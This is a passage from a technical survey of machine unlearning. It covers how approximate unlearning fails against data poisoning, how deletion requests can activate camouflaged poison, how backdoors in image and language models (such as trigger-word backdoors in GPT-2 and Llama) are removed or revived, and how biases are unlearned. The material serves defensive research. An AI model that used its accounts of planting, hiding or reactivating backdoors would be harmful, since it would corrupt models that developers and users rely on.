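In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight approximate unlearning methods. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples, so retraining without those examples would have fully removed the effects of the poisoning. The methods were fine-tuning on the retain set, with and without added noise; training only the last layers, from their current weights or from scratch; gradient ascent, alone and combined with fine-tuning; SCRUB; and SSD. Each could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training.

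They used an image network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, which they trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. The poisons were of three kinds:

- An indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on everything. The attacker picks a bad set of weights and alters some training images so that the loss has no slope at those weights. Training can then settle there.
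- A targeted poison makes the model misclassify particular inputs. For the image network, this was a chosen test photo, and the altered training images kept their correct labels. For GPT-2, it was a backdoor that responds to a trigger word such as "Disney".
- A Gaussian poison is random noise added to training examples. It barely affects the model's performance and serves as a tracer for whatever influence remains.

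The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the indiscriminate poison and ten rounds of unlearning. The original training took a hundred rounds.

| Repair | Accuracy with 750 poisoned images (%) | Accuracy with 1,250 poisoned images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 69.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.71 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 84.15 |
| Further training of the last layers | 71.20 | 63.80 |
| Last layers trained from scratch | 49.90 | 43.26 |
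| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24 | 89.24 |

Fine-tuning came within three points of retraining, while gradient ascent reduced the network to chance performance. But fine-tuning usually failed against the targeted and Gaussian poisons. Gradient ascent weakened both of them in the image network, though not in GPT-2. No method matched retraining against all the poisons, so a developer who tested only one could easily choose a method that fails against another.

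To measure the Gaussian poison, the tester keeps a copy of the noise ξ added to each image. The tester then takes the clean version of the image and computes g, the direction in which small changes to the pixels would increase the model's error fastest:

score = (ξ · g) / (s · length of g)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise never influenced the model, ξ and g are unrelated and the scores average zero. A higher average means the noise still influences the model. Most of the methods did well on an ordinary membership inference test, but this test showed that none had fully removed the poison's influence.

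Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples shift the weights much further than the same number of clean ones, so a method with a limited budget can't fully reverse the shift. The shift may also be at right angles to any that clean data would cause, so fine-tuning on clean data wouldn't reverse it. They tested both explanations on linear models built on a network's features, where the exact target can be calculated. The second explanation fits fine-tuning's failure against the targeted poison, but it is harder to reconcile with the table, where fine-tuning on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy.

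Yoon and colleagues value such tests because the poison's effect shows up on inputs outside the forget set, so a model can't pass just by refusing to reproduce the poisoned examples.

The study's title somewhat overstates the evidence. In the *Δ-Influence* tests, SCRUB and SSD removed poison when the list of poisoned examples was reasonably accurate. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that approximate methods are unreliable and that a developer has to test the repaired model for the particular attack.

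### When an honest deletion activates the poison

Retraining on D without S can also cause the harm, whereas in the cases so far it has at worst been useless. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who contributes two groups of training examples. One group teaches the model an error, and the other, the camouflage, counteracts it. Together they hardly change the model's predictions, so tests before release don't reveal the attack. The attacker later asks the company to delete the camouflage, and once the company complies, the remaining examples take effect.

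The company has done what the deletion guarantee requires. The camouflage is S and the poison is in the retain set, so even a perfect unlearning method has to reproduce the error.

Later attacks remove some of the signs that might expose such an attacker. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker doesn't tamper with the examples to be deleted, so inspecting them doesn't reveal the attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that several earlier attacks needed false labels or the deletion of records the attacker had not submitted. In their version, every label is correct and the attacker asks to delete only records they submitted, as a legitimate user would. *UBA-ORL* (2026) extends the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded actions and rewards.

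A company that grants deletion requests therefore has to test the model for backdoors again after the deletion, even if it tested before. If it then finds the poison, it can honor the person's request and still protect the model by removing the poison as well, since nobody has a right to keep their examples in the training data.

### What a repaired model should do

For a backdoor, the natural thing to measure is how often the trigger works:

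trigger success = P(model gives the attacker's label | the input carries the trigger and its true label is different)

Removing a backdoor should reduce the trigger's success rate to that of a model that was never poisoned, without lowering accuracy on clean inputs. This objective doesn't refer to a forget set, so it applies whether the repair used all the planted photos, a few of them or none.

The target rate for the backdoor behaviour is usually above zero. A model that has never seen a planted photo will still misread some stickered signs, because a sticker covers part of the sign. In a language model, the rate depends on the behaviour. An ordinary model will practically never write "MY NAME IS BOB" after an odd phrase, but many of its continuations will be cheerful without any trigger.

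Measuring only trigger success can also miss a remaining backdoor. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) studies trigger shifting, where the trigger still causes an error but produces a different wrong label. Gradient ascent can cause this because it lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of all the others, without favouring the correct one. The developer should therefore also measure triggered accuracy, which is Goel and colleagues' corrected accuracy for inputs with the trigger, and compare it with that of a clean model.

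### Estimating the trigger and training against it

Chapagain and colleagues' method, TICU, tries to make the trigger irrelevant. Suppose someone has poisoned a model that judges film reviews, without the developer's knowledge, so that it counts any review containing the meaningless word "cf" as positive.

1. Flag suspects. A clustering program groups the training reviews by how the model represents them internally. Poisoned reviews tend to form small, tight groups because they share a trigger.
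2. Estimate the trigger. The developer looks for words or phrases that are much more common among the suspects than elsewhere, and finds "cf".
3. Make pairs. The developer takes clean reviews, such as "A cinematic disaster", and adds "cf" to a copy of each.
4. Train the model to treat both members of a pair alike.

Training in the last step reduces this sum:

loss on clean reviews + 1.0 · (difference in outputs) + 0.1 · (difference in internal representations) + 0.05 · (squared distance from the original weights)

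The difference in outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SCRUB also uses, summed in both directions. If the model gives the clean review a 95% chance of being negative and the copy with "cf" a 5% chance, the difference is 5.3. If training raises the 5% to 90%, the difference falls to about 0.04. Shifting the trigger to another label wouldn't help, because the outputs would still differ.

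Removing the last term in the sum did the most damage. In one test on news articles, removing it raised the share of triggered texts that got the attacker's label from 9% to 41%.

Chapagain and colleagues compared TICU with gradient ascent and two related but gentler methods in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The models included three language models with about 7 billion weights. The main measure was the gap in triggered accuracy between the repaired model and one retrained on clean data, and TICU had the smallest gap in 30 combinations. In one of the hardest combinations, the trigger was a rare sentence structure rather than a word. A Llama model retrained on clean data correctly judged only 79.0% of the reviews rewritten to use that structure, presumably because the rewriting makes reviews harder to judge. TICU came within 0.4 points of that accuracy, while the closest other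 method was 12.1 points away.

The same kind of trigger also produced the worst failure. On news articles, a Mistral model repaired with TICU classified only 46.8% of triggered texts correctly, compared with 78.5% for a clean model. TICU relies on an estimate of the trigger, but Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurately the clustering finds poisoned texts, so it is unclear whether such failures come from a poor estimate or from the training that follows.

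### A condition for complete removal

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, turn the objective into a formal definition. Backdoor removal is complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a clean model on two sets of inputs:

repaired(x) = clean(x) for the clean inputs and for the triggered inputs

They then ask what training could achieve this. They treat the model's history as three successive tasks: learning the clean task, learning the backdoor, and unlearning the backdoor. They also assume that the network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights. Under these assumptions, the unlearning step must point in the opposite direction to the shift caused by the backdoor and at right angles to the shift caused by the clean task.

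Suppose a network has only two weights. Clean training moves them from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and the backdoor then moves them to (3, 2). Unlearning should change them by (0, −2), which undoes the backdoor without affecting what the network learned from clean data. If the backdoor had instead moved them by (1, 2), no step could be both directly opposite to that shift and at right angles to the shift from clean training, so a method would have to compromise.

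Some real attacks are like the second case, particularly those that leave the poisoned images correctly labeled. Real training mixes clean and poisoned data, and Zhu and colleagues justify treating them as separate tasks by saying that the two shifts are roughly at right angles. This is a weakness in the theory, because that condition is least secure for the attacks that are hardest to remove.

It still gives a practical rule for choosing training inputs, which is to use those that the backdoored model gives the attacker's label but a clean model would label correctly. Real triggered photos qualify, but the developer may not have any. Zhu and colleagues' method, BI-BAU, therefore searches for small changes to clean photos that have the same effect, then trains the model to give the changed photos their true labels. It alternates between searching and training, using the partly repaired model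 in place of the unknown clean one.

BI-BAU needs clean data equal to 5% of the training set, but no forget set. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the version that doesn't require the attacker's target label reduced the average trigger success rate across eight attacks from 99.6% to 1.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.6%, so the method removes backdoors better than it preserves accuracy.

A backdoor can remain in a network's weights even when its trigger rarely works. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited a single layer of a backdoored network and reduced trigger success to between 1.5% and 7.8%, although they knew only a tenth of the poisoned images. But the earlier layers still responded to the trigger, and the backdoor returned after one to ten steps of further training. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images was enough to restore it, while trigger success stayed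 near zero in a never-poisoned network after the same step. They also prove that testing outputs can't show whether the backdoor's features remain, because for any model one can build another that gives identical outputs and keeps all the old features in a hidden layer disconnected from the output.

Zhu and colleagues tested for this kind of reactivation with ten attacks, briefly fine-tuning the repaired networks on data that contained a few poisoned images. The trigger's average success rate rose from 10.8% to 77.7% in networks repaired with SAU, an earlier method, and from 3.9% to 12.5% in those repaired with BI-BAU. The BI-BAU result was close to the 10.0% measured after an idealised repair that used the real poisoned images, although one attack still reached 33.8%.

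This matters to a company that publishes a repaired model for others to fine-tune on data it doesn't control. It can also matter when outsiders can only send inputs, because an attacker may search for small changes to a photo that revive the backdoor. These searches succeeded 45.7% of the time against SAU and 5.8% against BI-BAU.

### Unknown triggers in language models

A developer who removes one backdoor from a language model may not know whether it has others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) that removing a known backdoor sometimes removes others as well.

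The researchers worked with six language models of 1 to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model switch to French or German, write positive or negative text, write entirely in capitals or in lower case, or write the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples they inserted the trigger and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there.

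In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that control capitals. Removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected the French one. In all the models, the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. Training on the same web text without any triggers left every backdoor in place, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression.

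Removing one backdoor also weakened others of a different origin. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted French and German backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor. Removing either the French or the German backdoor removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both.

To explain when removing one backdoor also removes another, the researchers measured how much each removal changes the activity of every component of the network when a given trigger is present. The distance between two removals is the sum of the differences between these changes. If removing the German backdoor changes the network's response to the French trigger in nearly the same way as removing the French backdoor does, the distance is small, and the French backdoor usually disappears. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation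 between this distance and the remaining trigger success averaged 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Trigger success tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then drop abruptly.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. The evidence is still limited. All the triggers consisted of three rare words, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of that kind. They did not test whether the effect extends to other kinds of trigger, such as a sentence structure or a date. Developers also can't use the distance to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

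### Reading the result against a never-poisoned twin

The objective refers to a model that was never poisoned, which researchers can train if they planted the backdoor themselves. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) train a twin of the poisoned model with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They apply the same repair to both models. The twin has no backdoor, so any accuracy it loses can't be due to removing one. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

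Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a model that had learned the BadNet trigger from CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and averaged the results over eleven repetitions. BackdoorBench, the benchmark software, doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins' training data includes ten poisoned images. The researchers accept a twin only if the trigger succeeds less than 5% of the time.

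| | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.65 | 90.64 | −1.01 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71 | 93.58 | −0.13 |
| Twin's lead, points | 2.06 | 2.94 | |

The first measure is trigger success, the share of triggered images to which a model gives the attacker's label. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model's rate was 1.5%. Accepted twins, which have no backdoor, have rates of 0.6% to 4.5% on CIFAR-10, so the repaired model is within their range. Reducing its rate to zero would not make it more like a clean model.

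Clean accuracy is less satisfactory. Fine-tuning lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by about one point but the twin's by only 0.13 points, so little of the poisoned model's loss is what fine-tuning does to any model. The repaired model is 2.94 points behind the repaired twin, and most of this gap existed before the repair. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor but did not close the gap. Xu and colleagues warn against attributing any particular share of the gap to the removal, because the poisoned model and the twin started from different levels of accuracy.

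A low starting accuracy can make a repair appear to improve the model. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench trains the poisoned models without reducing the size of the training steps, which leaves them less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning then raises their accuracy. The reported gain from one published method was 3.4 points on such a model. When Xu and colleagues ran the method's code on a matching model that had never been poisoned, accuracy rose by 2.43 points. It fell by 0.41 points when the matching model had been trained with a proper schedule.

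A developer with a real poisoned model usually can't build an exact twin, because that requires knowing which images to replace. A different clean model trained with the same recipe can serve as a substitute. For repairs whose results vary little between runs, such as fine-tuning, the substitute's accuracy after repair differed from the twin's by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. That is precise enough to detect a gap of three points, but not a tare of 0.13 points.

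A good result also applies only to the attack and training set-up tested. In a second set-up with 5% of the images poisoned, the trigger still worked 37% of the time after fine-tuning, which removed the BadNet backdoor in only one of eight models. Against four other attacks on BackdoorBench, fine-tuning and two related methods succeeded in a combined total of 1 of 69 attempts.

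## Removing a bias

Each record used to train a biased hiring model correctly states whom the managers invited to an interview. The bias shows only when someone compares decisions across many applicants, so inspecting the records individually would not reveal it. By contrast, an inspector who looks closely at a planted photo of a stop sign can see that its label is false.

### Why there is no natural forget set

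Suppose the records show that managers invited 800 of 1,000 qualified men and 500 of 1,000 qualified women. A model trained on these records will probably favour men. The developer could delete 375 of the 500 rejections of qualified women, leaving 500 invitations among 625 women, which matches the men's rate of 80%. Deleting 600 of the men's 800 invitations would also equalise the rates, at 50%. A model retrained after the first deletion would learn to invite most qualified people, while one retrained after the second would learn to invite only half. The developer can't tell from the records which of the two sets is the full harmful set B, and so has to decide what fair treatment would have been.

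Deleting the women's rejections also removes more than a third of the data on qualified women, the people the developer wants to help. A model usually makes more mistakes about a group when it has fewer examples of that group.

If one rejected woman asks the company to delete her record, the bias barely changes, because the model still learns the same pattern from the other 499 rejections.

*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the training examples responsible for a bias can be ordinary. Chen and colleagues trained a simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. In 95% of the training images, the digit had the usual colour for that digit. The model was right only 65% of the time on a balanced test set, because it often relied on colour. The researchers then estimated how much each training image contributed to the bias. The images that contributed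 most showed correctly labelled digits in their usual colour. The images that did most to reduce the bias came from the 5% with the unusual colour, so a developer who deleted odd-looking images to clean the data would probably have made the bias worse.

### Measuring the gap between groups

Since no forget set defines the bias, the developer needs some other way to say how large it is. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, compare a model's decisions for people who have the same true label but belong to different groups. For the hiring model, their measure is

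gap = ½ · (|P(invite | qualified man) − P(invite | qualified woman)| + |P(invite | unqualified man) − P(invite | unqualified woman)|)

If the model invites 80% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women, and 20% of unqualified men and 10% of unqualified women, the gap is the average of the two differences, (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. A model with a gap of zero satisfies "equalized odds".

To use the formula, the tester must know which applicants are qualified. If the tester treats the managers' past decisions as the true labels, a model that copies those decisions perfectly makes no errors for either group, so its gap is zero even though it has inherited all of the managers' bias. The labels have to come from another source, such as assessors who judged the applications without knowing the applicants' sex.

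The test also needs new applicants, because a model can reverse its answers on 375 deleted rejections and still turn down the next qualified woman. Such a model would meet the aim that Kurmanji and colleagues suggested for removing bias, which is maximal error on the forget set. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random also has a gap of zero, so the tester should report the accuracy for each group alongside the gap.

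### What ordinary deletion requests do to the gap

A company that never set out to remove a bias may still change one by honouring deletion requests. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, tested this with full retraining, SISA and AmnesiacML, a method that stores the weight changes from each batch of training data and later subtracts those from the batches that contained deleted records. They used three standard datasets:

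- Adult contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.
- Bank contains a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and the task is to predict who will open a term deposit.
- COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend.

Deleting a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the records had no clear effect on four measures of fairness. This is expected, because random deletion leaves the proportions between groups roughly unchanged.

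Zhang and colleagues then deleted half the records of a single group, such as half of the women's. Even this changed the fairness of a retrained model only slightly, and the choice of method mattered more. A version of SISA that puts the people most likely to request deletion into the same shards came closest to equal rates of favourable decisions in nine of ten combinations of dataset, attribute and group, and accuracy changed by less than 5%. They did not establish why, and the arrangement works only if the company can predict which group will request deletion. Oesterling and colleagues also cite Koch and Soll's finding that SISA comes at the expense of minority classes, so it would be rash to choose SISA for fairness.

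Oesterling and colleagues ran similar tests with logistic regression on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of high-school students, comparing racial groups. The Newton update of Guo and colleagues, which estimates the new lowest point of the loss from its slope and curvature, left almost the same gap as retraining. SISA and another approximate method, PRU, gave erratic results and sometimes left a larger gap than retraining.

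Oesterling and colleagues also deleted records from one group only. On the Adult dataset, where the minority makes up 10% of the data, the gap between groups in ordinary models shrank as they deleted minority records. They suggest that these records may have included outliers. However, deleting as many records as possible, practically the whole minority, also drastically reduced the model's performance. A smaller gap does little to help a group when the model has hardly any data left about it. There may also be a feedback loop, since people whom a model serves badly after such deletions have another reason to request deletion of their own records.

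A company can train for fairness from the start by adding a penalty to the loss. The version that Oesterling and colleagues use looks at every pair of people who have the same label but belong to different groups:

penalty = (sum of the differences between the two people's scores / number of cross-group pairs)²

This makes later deletions harder. With 1,000 people in each group, one person's record can appear in up to 1,000 pairs, and deleting it changes all of them. Most certified methods assume that the loss is a sum with one term per record, so they can't handle the penalty. Oesterling and colleagues derive a Newton update that corrects for the pairs. It was 2 to 20 times faster than retraining and kept the gap close to that of a model retrained with the penalty. They also prove that the gap can exceed the retrained model's only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

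The update from Oesterling and colleagues preserves the fairness that the penalty produced, but it doesn't repair a model that was already biased. The penalty also needs enough people from both groups. When they deleted 10% of the Adult dataset, all from the minority group, the fairness gaps of models trained with the penalty varied widely between runs, whether the models were retrained or updated. Models trained without the penalty didn't show this effect.

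### Cancelling a bias with counterfactual pairs

Fast Model Debias, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from a measured bias in a finished model. For the hiring model it would work like this:

1. Make pairs. Take applications the model was not trained on, and copy each one with only the applicant's sex changed.
2. Measure the bias. For each pair, take the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the same decision, then average over all pairs. If the model invites a man with 70% probability and the same applicant as a woman with 50%, that pair contributes 0.2.
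3. Trace the bias, if the training data are available. Estimate how much each training record contributes to it.
4. Update the weights so that the association between sex and decision cancels out.

The estimate in the third step is an influence function:

influence of z on the bias = −∇B · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the model's loss on the training record z, and H is the table of curvatures from the Newton update. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the record shifted the weights. Multiplying by ∇B, the slope of the bias, converts that shift into a change in the bias.

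A developer could now unlearn the most harmful records, but Chen and colleagues found a cheaper way that needs no training data:

new weights = w + Σ H⁻¹ (∇L(c) − ∇L(c′))

In this sum, c is an example that fits the bias, such as a woman's application labelled "reject", and c′ is the same application from a man, also labelled "reject". The update makes the model less likely to reject the woman and more likely to reject the man. The effects of the features the two applications share largely cancel out, so the model's other reasons for rejecting people should mostly remain.

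In the test with 3s and 8s, unlearning the harmful training images raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7% in 37 seconds. Using pairs from outside the training data raised it to 90.4% in 0.06 seconds.

The table shows the results for neural networks. In Colored MNIST, the task is to recognise ten digits, and 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour. CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces, and the network had learned to associate blond hair and attractiveness with gender. For all the tasks, the bias is the average from step 2, which ranges from 0 to 1.

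| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 38.6 | 71.7 | 0.586 | 0.303 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 94.9 | 93.4 | 0.421 | 0.072 |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 77.4 | 81.0 | 0.370 | 0.127 |
| Adult, gender | 85.4 | 81.9 | 0.0195 | 0.0005 |
| Adult, race | 84.6 | 83.8 | 0.0089 | 0.0013 |

The most important improvement was for the group on which the network was least accurate, where the repair raised accuracy from 47.4% to 87.2%. The average accuracy on blond hair does not show this gain. The repair took about three minutes, while the competing methods, which train the whole network to be less biased, took between seven and nineteen hours.

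Accuracy fell on the Adult dataset. Chen and colleagues explain that income is associated with gender and race in both the training and test data, so a model that relies on the association scores better. Successfully removing the bias may therefore lower measured accuracy somewhat.

Changing one attribute and leaving everything else alone is a narrow test, though. The Adult records also contain occupation and marital status, from which a model can often guess a person's gender. A model that ignores the gender entry but relies on such clues passes the test in step 2. Chen and colleagues' own comparison suggests how much this can matter. They repaired a logistic regression model on Adult with their method and with an older one that adjusts the model's decisions afterwards to equalise the odds. They scored both on three kinds of gender bias, where zero is ideal:

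| Repair | Effect of changing the gender entry | Unequal rates of favourable predictions | Unequal rates among people who deserve one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Model Debias | 0.0019 | 0.1438 | 0.0460 |
| Equalized-odds adjustment | 0.0247 | 0.5991 | 0.0021 |

Each method did best on the kind of bias it targets or something close to it. Fast Model Debias almost eliminated the effect of the gender entry but left a clear difference in how often men and women got a favourable prediction. The adjustment did far better on the measure limited to people who deserved a favourable prediction, but much worse on the other two. A developer has to decide which inequality matters in the application before comparing methods, because the choice of benchmark affects which method looks best.

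Chen and colleagues changed only the last layer of each network in their main tests. The earlier layers presumably represent gender as well as they did before, so someone who trains a new last layer on biased data could bring the bias back.

### Removing a feature from every record

Fast Model Debias leaves the model able to recognise gender but tries to make gender irrelevant to the decision. In *Don't Forget Too Much*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) aim to remove the feature itself, so that the model performs as though it had never seen the feature in any training example. A feature such as skin colour appears in every photo of a face, so a method that works on whole records would have to delete all those photos.

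For a table of job applications, a developer can delete the column that gives the applicant's sex and retrain. Photos have no such column. When the training photos come with labels for the unwanted feature, Xu and colleagues use three networks:

- The remover masks parts of each photo.
- The adversary looks at the masked photo and tries to detect the unwanted feature.
- The original model tries to do its usual task on the same masked photo.

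The developer trains the remover so that the adversary fails while the original model still succeeds, then fine-tunes the original model on the masked photos so that it learns to do without the feature. If the photos have no labels for the feature, the developer first trains one layer of the network so that different groups of its units respond to different visual patterns, then filters out the unwanted pattern and fine-tunes as before.

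Xu and colleagues consider membership inference an unsuitable test because the goal is to remove a feature, which is only part of a record. All the photos stay in the training data, and the model may retain information about them. Instead, they check how strongly the feature is still related to the model's task, how accuracy changes, and which parts of a photo influence the output.

Like the definition of a model that has never seen edges, their definition relies on a reference model that nobody can train, because nobody can collect photos of faces that show no sign of age or sex. A feature is also hard to isolate. If the managers tended to reject people with career breaks, and more women than men have had one, a model that doesn't use sex as a feature will still invite fewer women. Unlearning methods can't determine whether career breaks are a legitimate reason for rejection, so the developer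 has to decide.

Deleting the feature can even make the bias harder to remove. Oesterling and colleagues' penalty works only if the company knows each person's group. The tester needs the same information to compute the gap, so a company that deletes it everywhere can no longer check whether its model is fair.

### Moving the data away from a biased source

A developer can sometimes identify a biased source of data even if no single record is wrong. Suppose an old team made half of a company's hiring decisions, and a new team that the company trusts made the other half. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) treats each source as a probability distribution. The distribution of the edited data, p, should be far from the old team's distribution, p₁, and close to the new team's, p₂.

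They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SCRUB applies to a model's outputs and which here applies to the data:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx

It is the average, over records x drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable x is under q than under p. Distributional unlearning requires

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α (removal)

KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε (preservation)

The developer wants a large α and a small ε, but past a certain point one comes at the expense of the other. For bell curves with the same spread, Allouah and colleagues derive the smallest ε that is possible for a given α:

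ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², if α is at least KL(p₁‖p₂)

If KL(p₁‖p₂) = 1 and the developer demands α = 4, then ε = (2 − 1)² = 1. For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. With the old team's records centred on 0, the new team's are centred on 1.41, and α = 4 requires edited data centred on 2.83. The edited data would have to lie as far beyond the new team's records as the old team's records lie on the other side.

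Deleting all of the old team's records leaves p = p₂, which gives α = 1 and ε = 0. Deleting only some of them leaves a centre between 0 and 1.41. In this example, no amount of deletion from the old team's records can reach α = 4, so the developer would also have to change the trusted data.

ε limits how much the log-loss, a common measure of prediction error, may rise on the retained data, so the developer can choose it based on how much damage is tolerable. With KL(p₁‖p₂) = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows α ≈ 3.

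### Which records to delete first

If deleting all the unwanted records is too expensive, Allouah and colleagues propose starting with those furthest from the centre of the retained data. When the two distributions are close together, and leaving out constants, the share of unwanted records to delete for a given ε is

random deletion: 1 − √ε

selective deletion: 1 − ε^(1/4)

For ε = 0.01 this gives 90% for random deletion and 68% for selective deletion. The bounds for the removal condition have the same form, with 1 − α in place of ε.

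The fourth root arises because selective deletion reduces both the number of unwanted records and, by leaving the closest ones, their distance from the retained data. Random deletion reduces only their number. If number and distance each shrink in proportion to the share of unwanted records that remains, the pull of those records shrinks with the square of that share. The divergence depends on the square of the pull, and so on the fourth power of the share.

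Allouah and colleagues report savings of 15% to 82% from selective deletion compared with deleting everything. The savings over random deletion, calculated here from their figures, are smaller. For the real datasets, the target was to halve the model's accuracy or recall on the unwanted data.

| Unwanted data | Random deletion (%) | Selective deletion (%) | Saving over random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
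| Bell curve close to the retained one | 65 | 18 | 72 |
| Bell curve far from the retained one | 65 | 50 | 23 |
| Profane comments (Jigsaw) | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Spam text messages | 90 | 75 | 17 |
| Cat photos (CIFAR-10) | 80 | 50 | 38 |

None of these experiments removes a social bias, although Allouah and colleagues name removing harmful biases as an application. The target of halving recall on the profane comments also fits bias poorly, because a moderator is unlikely to want a model that detects half as many of the toxic ones. Deleting all the profane comments clearly damaged performance on the other comments, because profanity helps a model learn what toxic language looks like.

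The removal condition also doesn't specify what has to change. The divergence between two sets of hiring records is the sum of two parts, one for the applicants and one for the decisions given the applicants. If the old team mostly hired engineers and the new team mostly hired salespeople, deleting engineers' records moves the data far from p₁ but may leave the relation between sex and decision unchanged. Allouah and colleagues' theorem about trained models reflects this by subtracting the part for the applicants from the guaranteed increase in error on p₁.

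The method also assumes that somebody has sorted the records into unwanted and retained ones. If the same managers made all the decisions, there is no trusted source to move the model towards.

### Whether an inspector could tell the data apart

A single number such as α hides a lot about how two distributions differ. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace it with a curve. An inspector receives one record and must say whether it came from distribution P or distribution Q. The inspector raises a false alarm by answering Q when the record came from P, and misses by answering P when it came from Q. The trade-off function is

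T(P, Q)(a) = the lowest possible miss rate if the false-alarm rate is at most a

In the notation for the two hiring teams, the edited data must satisfy

T(p, p₁) ≤ f_d (removal)

T(p, p₂) ≥ f_c (preservation)

at every false-alarm rate. The developer chooses the curves f_d and f_c, for instance by taking them from pairs of bell curves with a spread of 1. If the pair for removal is 3 apart, an inspector who accepts 5% false alarms must be able to spot the old team's records with at most 9% misses. If the pair for preservation is 0.5 apart, an inspector with the same rate of false alarms must miss at least 87% of the new team's records.

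Pandey and Kulkarni prove that their conditions imply those of Allouah and colleagues. The curves in this example give α = 4.5 and ε = 0.125. They also give a more tangible guarantee about preservation. For any yes-or-no property of a record, such as "a woman whom the team invited", the share of records with that property differs by at most 20 percentage points between the edited data and the new team's data.

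The corresponding guarantee about removal only requires the edited data and the old team's data to differ by at least 87 points on some property, which may have nothing to do with women. A developer who wants to remove a bias therefore still has to check the relation between sex and decision directly.

Pandey and Kulkarni also found that random and selective deletion both achieve less than the theory allows. For well-separated bell curves in one dimension, selective deletion comes closer to the theoretical limit.

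### Stereotypes in language models

Chen and colleagues also tried Fast Model Debias on two language models, BERT and GPT-2. They took the pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset in which one sentence of each pair is more stereotyped than the other. They tested the models on a different dataset, StereoSet, so the results give some indication of whether the repair carries over to other data. The score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped association, and 50 is ideal.

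| Model | Kind of stereotype | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gender | 60.3 | 57.8 |
| BERT | Race | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| BERT | Religion | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 | Gender | 62.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2 | Race | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2 | Religion | 63.3 | 58.4 |

For gender and religion, the repair closed between 18% and 36% of the distance to 50. For race, both models got slightly worse. GPT-2's race score after the repair is identical to its gender score to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error. The largest improvement, on religion in GPT-2, came with a drop in how often the model preferred meaningful sentences to meaningless ones, from 91.0% to 86.1%. Bias-reduction methods that don't use unlearning did about as well overall, and one of them, SentenceDebias, did better on gender in GPT-2, with a score of 56.1.

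This is modest evidence that a repair can carry over from one set of sentences to another. Both collections test which associations a model rates as more likely, and a model could improve on that without treating people more equally when it performs a task. An average of 50 can also result from strong stereotypes that point in opposite directions. BERT and GPT-2 are tiny by 2026 standards and were never trained to be assistants, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. A company that wants to sort applications with a chatbot would learn more by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and by comparing its errors for men and women, measured against the judgement of assessors who never saw the names.

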